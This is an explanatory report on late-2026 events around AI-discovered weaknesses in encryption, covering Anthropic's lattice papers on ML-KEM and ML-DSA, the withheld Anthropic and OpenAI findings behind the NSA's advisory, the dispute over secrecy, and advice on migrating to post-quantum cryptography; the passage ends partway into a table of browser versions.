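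Others put more weight on the long-term doubts. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, reported that industry experts saw the findings as a reason to speed up the move to quantum-resistant systems. The new standards had just lost some of their theoretical support, but the systems they replace are much easier targets for a quantum computer. Page (2026) addressed both the immediate and long-term concerns in the headline *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried*.

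Some of the old exaggeration persisted. Information Age opened its article with "revelations that Anthropic's AI has cracked" the two algorithms, and explained only further down that the attack works at sizes nobody uses. The NSA's warning of December 2 added to the confusion because it urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography only two days after the papers appeared. Ben-Sasson and Information Age both discuss the warning alongside the lattice results, but Mowshowitz reports that it was prompted by the separate findings that Anthropic and OpenAI have not published.

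### Checks on the mathematics

Along with the papers, Anthropic released versions of its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Martin explains that Lean confirms that the proofs establish a set of formally written statements, but someone still has to confirm that those statements mean the same as the theorems in the papers. Anthropic said that so far only AI models had made that comparison.

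This leaves people much less to check than Chen's readers had in 2024, but anyone comparing the statements must know both lattice theory and Lean.

Aaronson, Ryan and Ben-Sasson discussed the result in public without reporting an error. Mowshowitz's timeline of the affair, which runs to December 4, lists neither a challenge to the papers nor a completed outside review.

The Lean proofs cover the theorems in the papers, not CIRG's estimate for ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Other researchers could test that estimate if the group published its assumptions. They could also much better judge Anthropic's unsuccessful attempt to make the attack practical if the company described what its models tried and for how long.

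## The findings that AI companies did not publish

Two days after Anthropic's lattice papers came out, the US government announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in encryption that people already use. Nobody has published these findings, and almost everything the public knows about them comes from a few short official statements made between December 2 and December 5.

### The US statements of December 2

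On Wednesday, December 2, the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It repeated the familiar warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Its new reason was that "Frontier SI companies" (SI stands for superintelligence) had reported "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptography that people already use. The agency called these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

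The NSA published a technical advisory with the press release, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, which consists mainly of steps for operators. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, points out that the agency never claims in the advisory that someone has broken an algorithm. The NSA also does not name the companies or describe what they found.

The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued a much calmer joint statement. They wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes the start of the same sentence, where the agencies call this their "current assessment, in consultation with these technology companies", so the reassurance came partly from the companies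 that had made the discoveries.

The NSA had told one audience to act quickly and another not to worry. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) lists three ways people had interpreted the agency: "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". Both messages can be right, because different people have different secrets. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. An attack that might become affordable in ten years is urgent for whoever holds those secrets, but hardly matters to someone who encrypts only shopping orders.

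The agencies' denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat is also weaker than it sounds, because it would still be accurate if the threat were immediate but only a few organizations could carry out the attack. Valsorda thinks the agencies may have meant this. They have not explained the wording, and whoever drafted it may only have wanted to reassure people.

Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's call for a faster transition. Their support showed that they took the warning seriously, but it added no information about the findings. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

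Anthropic's lattice results did not fit the warning well, because they concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two algorithms the NSA was urging people to adopt. At first it was easy to assume the warning was about these results, since they were the only new ones outsiders could read. Otto, for instance, wrote that the warning followed Anthropic's disclosures about the two algorithms.

### NIST and the British confirmation

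NIST (2026) posted a short statement on the afternoon of Thursday, December 3. Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security, summarizes it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). NIST wrote that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to speed up their migrations. It also said it was reviewing the older, "quantum-vulnerable" standards and would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring them.

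"Quantum-vulnerable" describes both RSA and elliptic curves, so the term does not show which of them, if either, has a new problem. Soghoian adds that when NIST expressed confidence, it appeared to be referring to the published lattice papers. If he is right, NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, did not directly address the withheld findings that three other agencies had announced the day before. The new timetable may be more informative, particularly if NIST sets a much earlier date for one family of algorithms than for another.

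Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disclosed more, which settled the previous day's confusion. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on Thursday that "there has been a discovery" and that it was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he said the discovery concerned algorithms "currently in use" and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice results.

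Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He said there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that it would remain "the domain of national security". No other official came as close to describing the resources an attack would require. If only states could carry out an attack, most people's bank accounts are safe for now, as he said, but diplomats and defense contractors are at greater risk.

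Whitehouse's word "valid" is the clearest official sign that somebody has checked the work, but he did not say who. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred questions to the NSA about who made it and why the details were secret. British cryptographers may have verified the result themselves or relied on American colleagues.

Britain's NCSC also kept its timetable. It still wants organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse insisted that this date had never been optional. The agency also stressed its existing timelines in its notice about the US advisory. NIST, however, was preparing to bring its dates forward. The difference may reflect how ambitious each schedule already was, but it suggests that the NCSC did not expect a general emergency in the coming months.

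### What Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged

The Financial Times reported on December 3 that Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses. The two companies confirmed this on December 5, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) published the same joint statement, each putting its own name first.

The two companies wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not the programming. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They had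 restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". This drops "widespread" from the government's wording and adds "to the public", which again leaves open the possibility of a threat to a small number of valuable targets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement to suggest that the companies' technology is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography, which they may believe but did not write.

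The word "separately" leaves open whether both companies found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find it too. If they found different ones, more algorithms may need replacing. Whitehouse referred to "a discovery" and the NSA to "discoveries", but neither wording settles the question.

The acknowledgment also suggests that Anthropic's announcement of November 30 was incomplete. Anthropic said then that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, which was accurate as far as anyone knows. But the NSA published its advisory only two days later, so Anthropic almost certainly knew already that it had found separate weaknesses in cryptography people use. Anyone who took the announcement as reassurance about AI and encryption in general was missing this fact. Anthropic was consulting the government about what it could disclose,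 which may explain the omission, but it could have said more explicitly that its reassurance applied only to the four papers.

The White House shared the companies' statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who wrote that it was critical for AI companies to "act responsibly". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated release as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaos of the preceding days and quotes an unnamed US official: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." By then cryptocurrency prices had plunged and cybersecurity companies' shares had soared. According to a CoinDesk story quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), four bitcoin wallets inactive for nearly 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the government's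 warning.

Taken together, the statements answer some basic questions and leave out most of what a security engineer would want to know.

| Question | What officials or the companies have said |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months" |
| What kind are they? | Mathematical weaknesses, not coding errors |
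| Which algorithms have them? | Some in current use, none of them named |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No |
| Would an attacker need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |
| What would an attack cost? | Not disclosed |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not disclosed |
| Who checked the findings? | Not disclosed, though Whitehouse called the discovery valid |

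The most important unpublished detail is the resources an attack would require. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken the assumptions behind the affected standards or defeat them completely. Cryptographers would call either one a break, but without a figure for the resources required, the public can't tell whether the break is practical.

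### Two readings of the advisory

Since the agencies named no broken algorithm, engineers looked for hints in the NSA's instructions. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, published the most influential analysis on the day the advisory appeared. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The two main ones are P-256, a NIST standard, and Curve25519. He said they protect most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum key exchange.

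Valsorda reads the NSA advisory as an instruction to abandon 256-bit curves. His main evidence is a passage in which the NSA tells operators to list the algorithms they use and to look particularly for unapproved ones. The NSA's examples of unapproved algorithms include every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, so they cover P-256. They also include EdDSA, a family of signature schemes whose most common member uses Curve25519, but not RSA. Elsewhere in the advisory, the NSA accepts either RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a minimum when operators update root certificates, the long-term keys on which all other certificates depend. It also allows 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems.

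He also infers that the attack is classical. The NSA attributed the new threat to discoveries by AI companies and mentioned quantum computing separately. He thinks a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without great progress in building quantum computers, which nobody had announced. He sees signs of haste in the NSA's decision to accept a widely available hybrid of ML-KEM and Curve25519 for key exchange, because the agency had previously recommended against hybrids.

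Valsorda presents this as an inference, in a post he says he drafted hastily. He is less certain about RSA and P-384, which he thinks "might" be fine temporarily. The NSA has not confirmed any of it.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on migrations of this kind, respects Valsorda's judgment but finds the same text inconclusive. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the advisory to include them "with or without a new attack". Garrett, who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving one off its list does not mean the agency considers it insecure.

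Hurst has a strong objection to the part of Valsorda's argument that relies on the list. If the NSA would have printed nearly the same list in an ordinary year, the list is weak evidence of anything new. The objection does not explain why the agency relaxed its position on hybrids, but that change indicates haste, not which algorithm caused the haste.

Hurst's simpler explanation for the urgency was that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces its own systems. He left open whether the lattice papers had prompted the agencies' statement. Three days later, the companies confirmed that specific weaknesses unrelated to those papers had prompted it, so a general worry about AI's progress no longer seems enough to explain the urgency. But they did not say the weaknesses were in elliptic curves, so Hurst's caution on that point still holds. He and Valsorda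 agree that people should move to post-quantum cryptography quickly.

Bellovin largely agreed with Valsorda. He writes on SMBlog that some AI system has apparently found a method "about good enough to threaten" certain curves, and that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests the models have made no progress on factoring. If so, the November rumor about RSA-2048 was wrong. He presents this as speculation and says nobody outside knows the actual risk. He also relies on Valsorda's post, which he calls the best close analysis he has seen, so his agreement is a second opinion about the same few sentences and adds no new evidence.

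One other report does not obviously depend on the advisory's wording. Soghoian writes that Bruce Schneier edited a post of December 3 to add that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. His source is anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell whether that person had seen the findings or heard about them from someone else. Soghoian also summarizes a LinkedIn post by Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA. Joyce argues that people are reading too much into the advisories and that the matter is a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

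By December 3 the public evidence had not changed much. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair description of the public evidence, but it could not establish what the companies had shown the NSA.

### Prince's warning

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had more information than all these readers because his company had received a briefing. He wrote on X, in a post that Tsai reproduces, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He called the matter "a big deal", said he could not yet give all the details, and added, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography."

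This covers nearly all the public-key cryptography in use before the post-quantum standards. Constantin understood Prince to be telling engineers to treat RSA as affected too, which goes well beyond Valsorda's reading. But Prince was telling people what to assume and did not say what anyone had broken. Someone who knows which algorithm has a problem, and must not reveal it, might name both to avoid giving it away. He may also have thought that organizations should replace everything at once rather than one algorithm at a time.

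Prince then "walked back" his strong statements and told people to "follow the NSA guidelines", according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026). Under those guidelines, an operator can keep using large RSA keys or P-384 for a while where nothing better is available. Someone who had acted on Prince's first post would have treated all RSA as suspect.

Shostack reports that Prince gave different advice, but not that he withdrew what he had said about RSA, so the episode reveals little about which algorithms the findings affect. It does confirm that at least one company beyond the two AI developers knew something by December 2 and considered it serious. Cloudflare had already put post-quantum encryption on much of its traffic, so a rush to adopt it would also benefit Cloudflare's business.

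### The dispute over secrecy

Soghoian objects more to the near silence of the people best placed to explain an attack than to withholding it. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one statement late in the day. The statement named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page or news pages. Academic cryptographers have mostly said nothing about the private findings. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which much of the field distrusts.

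He says the academics are silent because those who know are, "as I understand it, sworn to secrecy", and would risk losing access to information about the most significant event of their careers if they spoke out. He does not name anyone or cite an agreement. If he is right, the people who could correct a false rumor about RSA or P-256 have a strong personal reason not to.

Soghoian worries that organizations will panic. He says the result would probably resemble the effort to fix the Y2K bug, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change can take an important system offline, and an organization that doesn't know which algorithm has the weakness may spend the first weeks replacing the wrong one.

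In their joint statement of December 5, the companies said they test what their models can do with cryptography before release because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They considered this ordinary good practice, since people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. They also said they were tightening security around their most capable models and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

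The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. According to their paraphrase, she argued in a December 4 article for Fortune that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson reads this part of the statement as a reply to people who want to restrict cryptographic research by US AI companies.

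Goldwasser's argument supports doing the research more than it supports keeping the results secret for long. If adversaries can make the same discoveries, withholding the details helps only until they do, and nobody knows how long that will take. The companies seem to accept this. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and are moving most of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. Because they know the findings, their schedule is some evidence of the danger. It suggests that they do not expect attacks on their own systems within weeks, but no longer feel safe waiting several years.

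There is a good case for withholding a method that would let someone forge signatures or read private traffic tomorrow, but a weaker one for withholding everything else. Naming the affected algorithms would help defenders decide what to replace first, though it would also help attackers decide where to look. The agencies' compromise may have combined the disadvantages of disclosure and secrecy. They published a list detailed enough for Valsorda to draw a specific conclusion within a day, and any foreign intelligence service can read his post. If he is right, attackers have the hint while cautious organizations are still waiting for confirmation, and if he is wrong, many engineers are hurrying to replace the wrong curves.

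The government could say whether recorded traffic is at risk, who has checked the findings, and when it expects to publish more, all of which would help an attacker very little. It could also say roughly who could afford an attack, as Whitehouse already has. None of the statements from December 2 to 5 gives a date for publishing the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is an embargo to protect users during a migration or indefinite secrecy.

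Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies did. The companies say the flaws "have always existed", and the agency says it is the country's largest employer of mathematicians. The documents Edward Snowden leaked revealed very little about its codebreaking. Soghoian has no evidence that the NSA knew, and he says only people with access to classified information could say whether it did. If it did, he argues, the country could have started a careful migration years ago instead of a rushed one now.

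US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the public about security flaws they find. Soghoian considers it tilted toward secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let attackers read passwords and keys from servers. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it. The agency denied this. The US government is now advising the companies on what to disclose about the withheld findings, and the NSA, which would benefit from reading foreign traffic, may be among the advisers. The companies have not said which officials they consult.

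### CIRG and the withheld findings

There is no public sign that CIRG has reviewed the withheld findings or issued a second statement. Neither the NSA's press release nor the companies' joint statement mentions the group. When Soghoian described the situation on December 4, he linked only to CIRG's first statement, which concerns the lattice papers.

Individual members of the group may have seen the findings. The members include experts on elliptic curves and on attacks against deployed systems, so a company looking for outside reviewers might well have contacted some of them. Nobody has said publicly that this happened, but a member who had agreed to secrecy could not say so.

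Even without access to the findings, CIRG could have helped that week by publishing a short statement on what the official texts did and did not establish, as Valsorda and Hurst did on their own blogs. With access, it could have told the public whether independent cryptographers agreed that there was no immediate threat. Instead, people had to rely for that assurance on two companies that had made the discoveries and on governments that would not describe them.

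## What organizations have been advised to do

CIRG gave its only published advice on November 30, in its assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers. The NSA's warning two days later concerned different algorithms, so security teams had to consider two problems at once. Officials that week still advised organizations to switch to post-quantum systems, and to do so faster.

### CIRG's recommendations

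CIRG recommends that organizations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Those that delay will keep using RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than Anthropic's lattice attack needs. The withheld findings strengthen the case for moving because they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

CIRG advises organizations that adopt those standards to choose the highest security level each application can support. It gives no reason, but a larger security margin leaves more time to react if someone improves an attack. The higher level adds little overhead on most machines. A public key takes 1,184 bytes in ML-KEM-768 and 1,568 bytes in ML-KEM-1024. A laptop user would not notice the difference, but it might be a problem for a battery-powered sensor with a slow radio link.

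CIRG also encourages hybrids and systems that let their owners replace an algorithm quickly. Both are precautions in case the experts are wrong about a particular algorithm.

The group's strongest wording is for NIST and other standards bodies, which it wants to prioritize public-key systems "based on diverse designs", so that fewer depend on structured lattices. Alternatives exist, but their public keys are large. FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, has public keys of about 10 kilobytes or more. Classic McEliece, which uses error-correcting codes, needs more than 250 kilobytes. Keys that large would be impractical for a browser that opens dozens of connections to load one page, but manageable for two offices that set up a key once a day. The Netherlands already recommends both systems for TLS alongside ML-KEM, always in hybrids, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives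 by Country and Region*.

CIRG's last request is that AI companies report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. If companies publish only successful attacks, nobody can tell whether a system survived months of work by the best models or was never tested with one. But a full list of the systems that resisted would also reveal, by omission, which ones had not, so Anthropic and OpenAI could give a full account of their failed attempts only after they disclose the successful ones.

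### How a hybrid combines two secrets

The most widely available hybrid for web traffic has the unwieldy name X25519MLKEM768. It joins ML-KEM-768 to X25519, a key exchange that uses the elliptic curve Curve25519. When a browser connects to a server:

1. The browser makes two unrelated pairs of keys, one for X25519 and one for ML-KEM, and sends both public keys.
2. The server makes its own X25519 pair and combines its private key with the browser's public key. This gives a first secret of 32 bytes. The server then uses the browser's ML-KEM public key to produce a second 32-byte secret and a scrambled version of it.
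3. The server sends back its X25519 public key and the scrambled secret. The browser uses its two private keys to obtain the same two secrets.
4. Both sides join the secrets into one string of 64 bytes and feed it through a hash-based function, which produces the keys for the session.

trackr.live's *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026* points to a NIST publication, SP 800-227, for this kind of construction. The session keys depend on both secrets, so an attacker who has recovered one still has to guess 32 unknown bytes, which means trying up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

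An attacker has to break both X25519 and ML-KEM to read the session. If only ML-KEM is broken, X25519 still protects the session from ordinary computers, but anyone who recorded the traffic could read it after building a large enough quantum computer. Including X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction.

Engineers originally paired ML-KEM with X25519 because they did not fully trust the newer algorithm. When Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, prepared its first experiments, Schanck (2024) wrote in *Intent to prototype* that the company would pair every use of Kyber, as ML-KEM was then called, with X25519. If Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves is right, ML-KEM now provides most of the protection, and X25519 is a much weaker backup than its users thought. The hybrid would still be far better than X25519 alone. But anyone who also worries about the lattice mathematics behind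 ML-KEM would need to pair it with something else, such as a system that uses error-correcting codes.

A hybrid key exchange also doesn't prove who is at the other end. An attacker who can forge the signatures on a bank's certificate can pose as the bank and complete a hybrid exchange with the customer. Signatures need their own hybrids, in which the recipient requires both signatures to be valid. Valsorda recommends one for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers. It pairs ML-DSA with Ed25519, an older signature scheme that also uses Curve25519.

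### Replacing a signature algorithm

Cryptographic agility is supposed to save work when an organization changes its cryptographic algorithms. For example, a company that sells electronic door locks might have a website, a phone app and thousands of control boxes on customers' walls. It signs everything with ECDSA, a signature scheme, on the elliptic curve P-256, and now wants to switch to ML-DSA.

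**Inventory.** A company has to find every place where something makes or checks a signature, including in code it bought from others. This is hard even for specialists. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal AI tool that Cloudflare is building to find the cryptography in its own code. Hale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who would also list the algorithms a company used in the past and any earlier theft of its encrypted data, because the thieves may soon be able to read that data.

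**Software.** A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, so a program that reserves exactly 64 bytes will fail. An agile program leaves room for larger signatures and reads the name of the algorithm from a setting that the company can change. Every control box must be able to check ML-DSA signatures before the company starts to use them. The update that adds this ability is signed with P-256, so the company has to send it while that signature can still be trusted. Once every box has the update, the company must turn P-256 off. Otherwise an attacker could forge a P-256 signature instead of an ML-DSA one, which is called a downgrade attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that organizations must also replace passwords and other secrets that the old systems exposed.

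The lock company can make a new key for its website in minutes, but browsers will accept it only with a certificate from a certificate authority (CA), a company that confirms which key belongs to which site. The CA has its own certificate, called an intermediate, signed with a root key that the browser maker trusts. Every signature in this chain has to change before the site is fully post-quantum, and the lock company controls neither the intermediate's key nor the root key.

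**Hardware.** Each control box has a chip that checks the signature on its software at startup. The manufacturer built the key and algorithm for this check into the chip, and no update can change them. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs told Hale that laptops, routers and badge readers have the same problem and that their owners will have to replace them, which few have budgeted for. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg suggests routing old devices' traffic through a tunnel with post-quantum encryption as a stopgap. The tunnel keeps the messages secret, but the chip would still accept malicious software with a forged signature.

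Garrett describes a case in which the newer algorithm could be the worse choice. Many laptops keep the key that proves their identity in a security chip, and most such chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, which is much slower at signing. A company could instead use a stronger algorithm and store the key on the laptop's disk, where it is easier to steal. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from the chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the key in the chip is still safer, but nobody outside the small group that knows the withheld findings can make the comparison.

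### The NSA's steps and deadlines

Hale lists the six steps in the NSA's advisory. The NSA advises operators to find out where they use cryptography, move web services to TLS 1.3, set up post-quantum certificate authorities, replace certificates and the keys that sign code, and update software and firmware. For systems that cannot be upgraded, it advises them to decide which matter most and monitor the network for weak cryptography still in use. TLS 1.3 comes early because post-quantum key exchange does not work with older versions of TLS.

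The agency prioritizes firmware signatures and keys built into hardware. It wants buyers to write post-quantum requirements into contracts and check that new devices have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, because equipment bought today may stay in service for decades.

The NSA wrote this advice for national security systems, so other organizations, such as hospitals and shops, can follow it but don't have to. Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, which also puts pressure on suppliers that sell the same products to other customers. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* sets dates for the US military, and Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* gives the final date for national security systems as it stood before the December advisory.

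| Who has to act | What they have to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From January 1, 2027 |
| Civilian federal agencies | Move their most important systems | End of 2030 for key exchange, end of 2031 for signatures |
| US military | Support PQC in every system or retire the system | End of 2030 |
| US military | Use PQC in every system, with some exceptions | End of 2031 |
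| All national security systems | Be quantum-resistant | 2035 |

CIRG set no deadlines, and its advice also differs from the NSA's, most clearly on hybrids. CIRG encourages them as protection against a mistake in the new mathematics. The NSA only tells operators how to configure one if they need it, which Valsorda considers a reversal of all its earlier recommendations. According to trackr.live, the agency's rules already permitted hybrids during the transition, so the change may be smaller than he thinks. The NSA has some reason to be reluctant, since a hybrid adds code that could contain errors and requires a second migration later to remove the older algorithm. But CIRG's advice seems better for an organization that is free to choose, because the added protection takes only 32 extra bytes.

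They also differ on how varied the algorithms should be. According to Valsorda, the NSA's approved list has only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. A short list is simpler to enforce and helps different products work together, but both algorithms rely on structured lattices, and CIRG wants to reduce that dependence.

Britain's NCSC gave calmer advice than the NSA. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, quoted by Otto, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. He advised organizations to use the NCSC's recommended TLS settings and to ask their cloud providers about their plans.

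### What the large companies did

The eight companies backed the government's call on December 2 in two sentences. In the text, published as Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they also said they were helping others migrate, but they promised nothing specific and gave no dates.

The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from March 15, 2027. Anyone visiting a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. A site's own key may still use P-256 for now, but Google urges operators to replace it. Garrett explains that a browser might treat the two differently because someone who breaks a website's key can impersonate only that site, while someone who breaks an intermediate certificate authority's key can issue certificates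 for any site.

In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys that Chrome trusts. He found that about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on one of them, while Google estimates 25%. About two-thirds of the affected certificates come from Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, which Hurst founded. He says it chose P-256 because its signatures were smaller and faster to check than those of the larger curve, P-384. Experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time, so P-384 seemed to offer no benefit. That reasoning did not account for a new attack by ordinary computers that might weaken P-256 more.

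Most website owners won't notice anything, because their certificates will expire and renew before March. Certificate authorities have much less time, because a 90-day certificate issued after December 15 would still be valid on the deadline and so has to come from an intermediate without a P-256 key. Hurst notes that many operations teams freeze changes in these weeks. The work will be easiest for authorities that already have a second chain to issue from. DigiCert has 53 elliptic-curve intermediates on larger curves and 11 on P-256, while Google Trust Services has nine on P-256 and none on a larger curve.

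Google did not explain its decision. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, notes that the announcement mentions neither the NSA nor cryptanalysis. Hurst, who had found the NSA's list of algorithms inconclusive, now writes that Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's reading of it. Google's willingness to disrupt its own certificate business suggests that it takes a weakness in P-256 seriously, but it may be acting on the same public hints as everyone else.

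Mozilla was franker and set no deadline for P-256. According to the German post, Mozilla's cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They assumed a "substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis" of at least one widely used public-key system, which might allow well-funded states to attack valuable targets. Because Mozilla's plan rests on this assumption, it adds no independent evidence about the curve. TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026) reports that Firefox 164, due on January 26, will prefer P-384 whenever a site doesn't offer post-quantum key exchange. AsiaOne's headline, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), slightly overstates both plans, since neither browser is about to reject every use of P-256.

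Companies also moved up the deadlines for their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. As recently as December 2, Otto gave 2029 as Google's target for its internal systems. These companies write much of their own software and employ cryptographers, so their schedules are a poor guide to how quickly a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment could do the same.

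### Current use, and why signatures lag

Post-quantum key exchange is already common. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use it. In April, Cloudflare (2026) put the share of human traffic at just over 65%. Mozilla's figure for Firefox is lower, at about 52% of connections, because it includes sites that have not turned the feature on, whereas Cloudflare turned it on for all its customers in 2022. Cloudflare's figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, and GeekRadar warns that the connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use older cryptography.

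Almost none of these connections has a post-quantum certificate. Shachar Hirshberg of the security company Artemis told Hale that 95% of the certificates Artemis sees at its customers use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.

Signatures seemed less urgent than key exchange because an attacker cannot record a connection today and impersonate the server in it later, as Let's Encrypt's *Post-Quantum-Crypto Roadmap* explains. A new attack that runs on ordinary computers would remove that reason to wait, and Valsorda now considers post-quantum signatures an immediate need.

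They are also harder to deploy. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) reports Cloudflare's warning that organizations underestimate this work, because proving identity involves outside vendors, old systems and users' devices. Encryption, by contrast, can often be updated centrally.

The other obstacle is the size of post-quantum signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, the figure in the title of Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*. A web connection can easily involve five signatures, counting the certificate chain and the public logs that record certificates. Five P-256 signatures take 320 bytes, while five of the smallest ML-DSA signatures take 12,100 bytes, all before the page starts to load. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026)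 describes an effort at the body that writes internet standards to solve this performance problem.

The leading proposal is called Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate authority hashes a large batch of certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole batch. The authority signs only that hash. A website proves that its certificate belongs to the batch by providing one hash for each level of the tree. A batch of a million certificates has about 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof is about 640 bytes. Browsers fetch the large signature separately and reuse it for many sites.

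Google plans to support these certificates in Chrome and expects authorities to offer them very early in 2027. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March. GeekRadar notes that Cloudflare still needs Google's approval before Chrome will trust its certificates, so the first ones may be issued before most visitors benefit.

### What users can do themselves

An ordinary user can do one useful thing, which is to install updates. *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* is a free web page that tests a visitor's browser. *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026) lists the first versions with support for the hybrid:

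| Browser | First version with the hybrid | Released |
|---|---|---|
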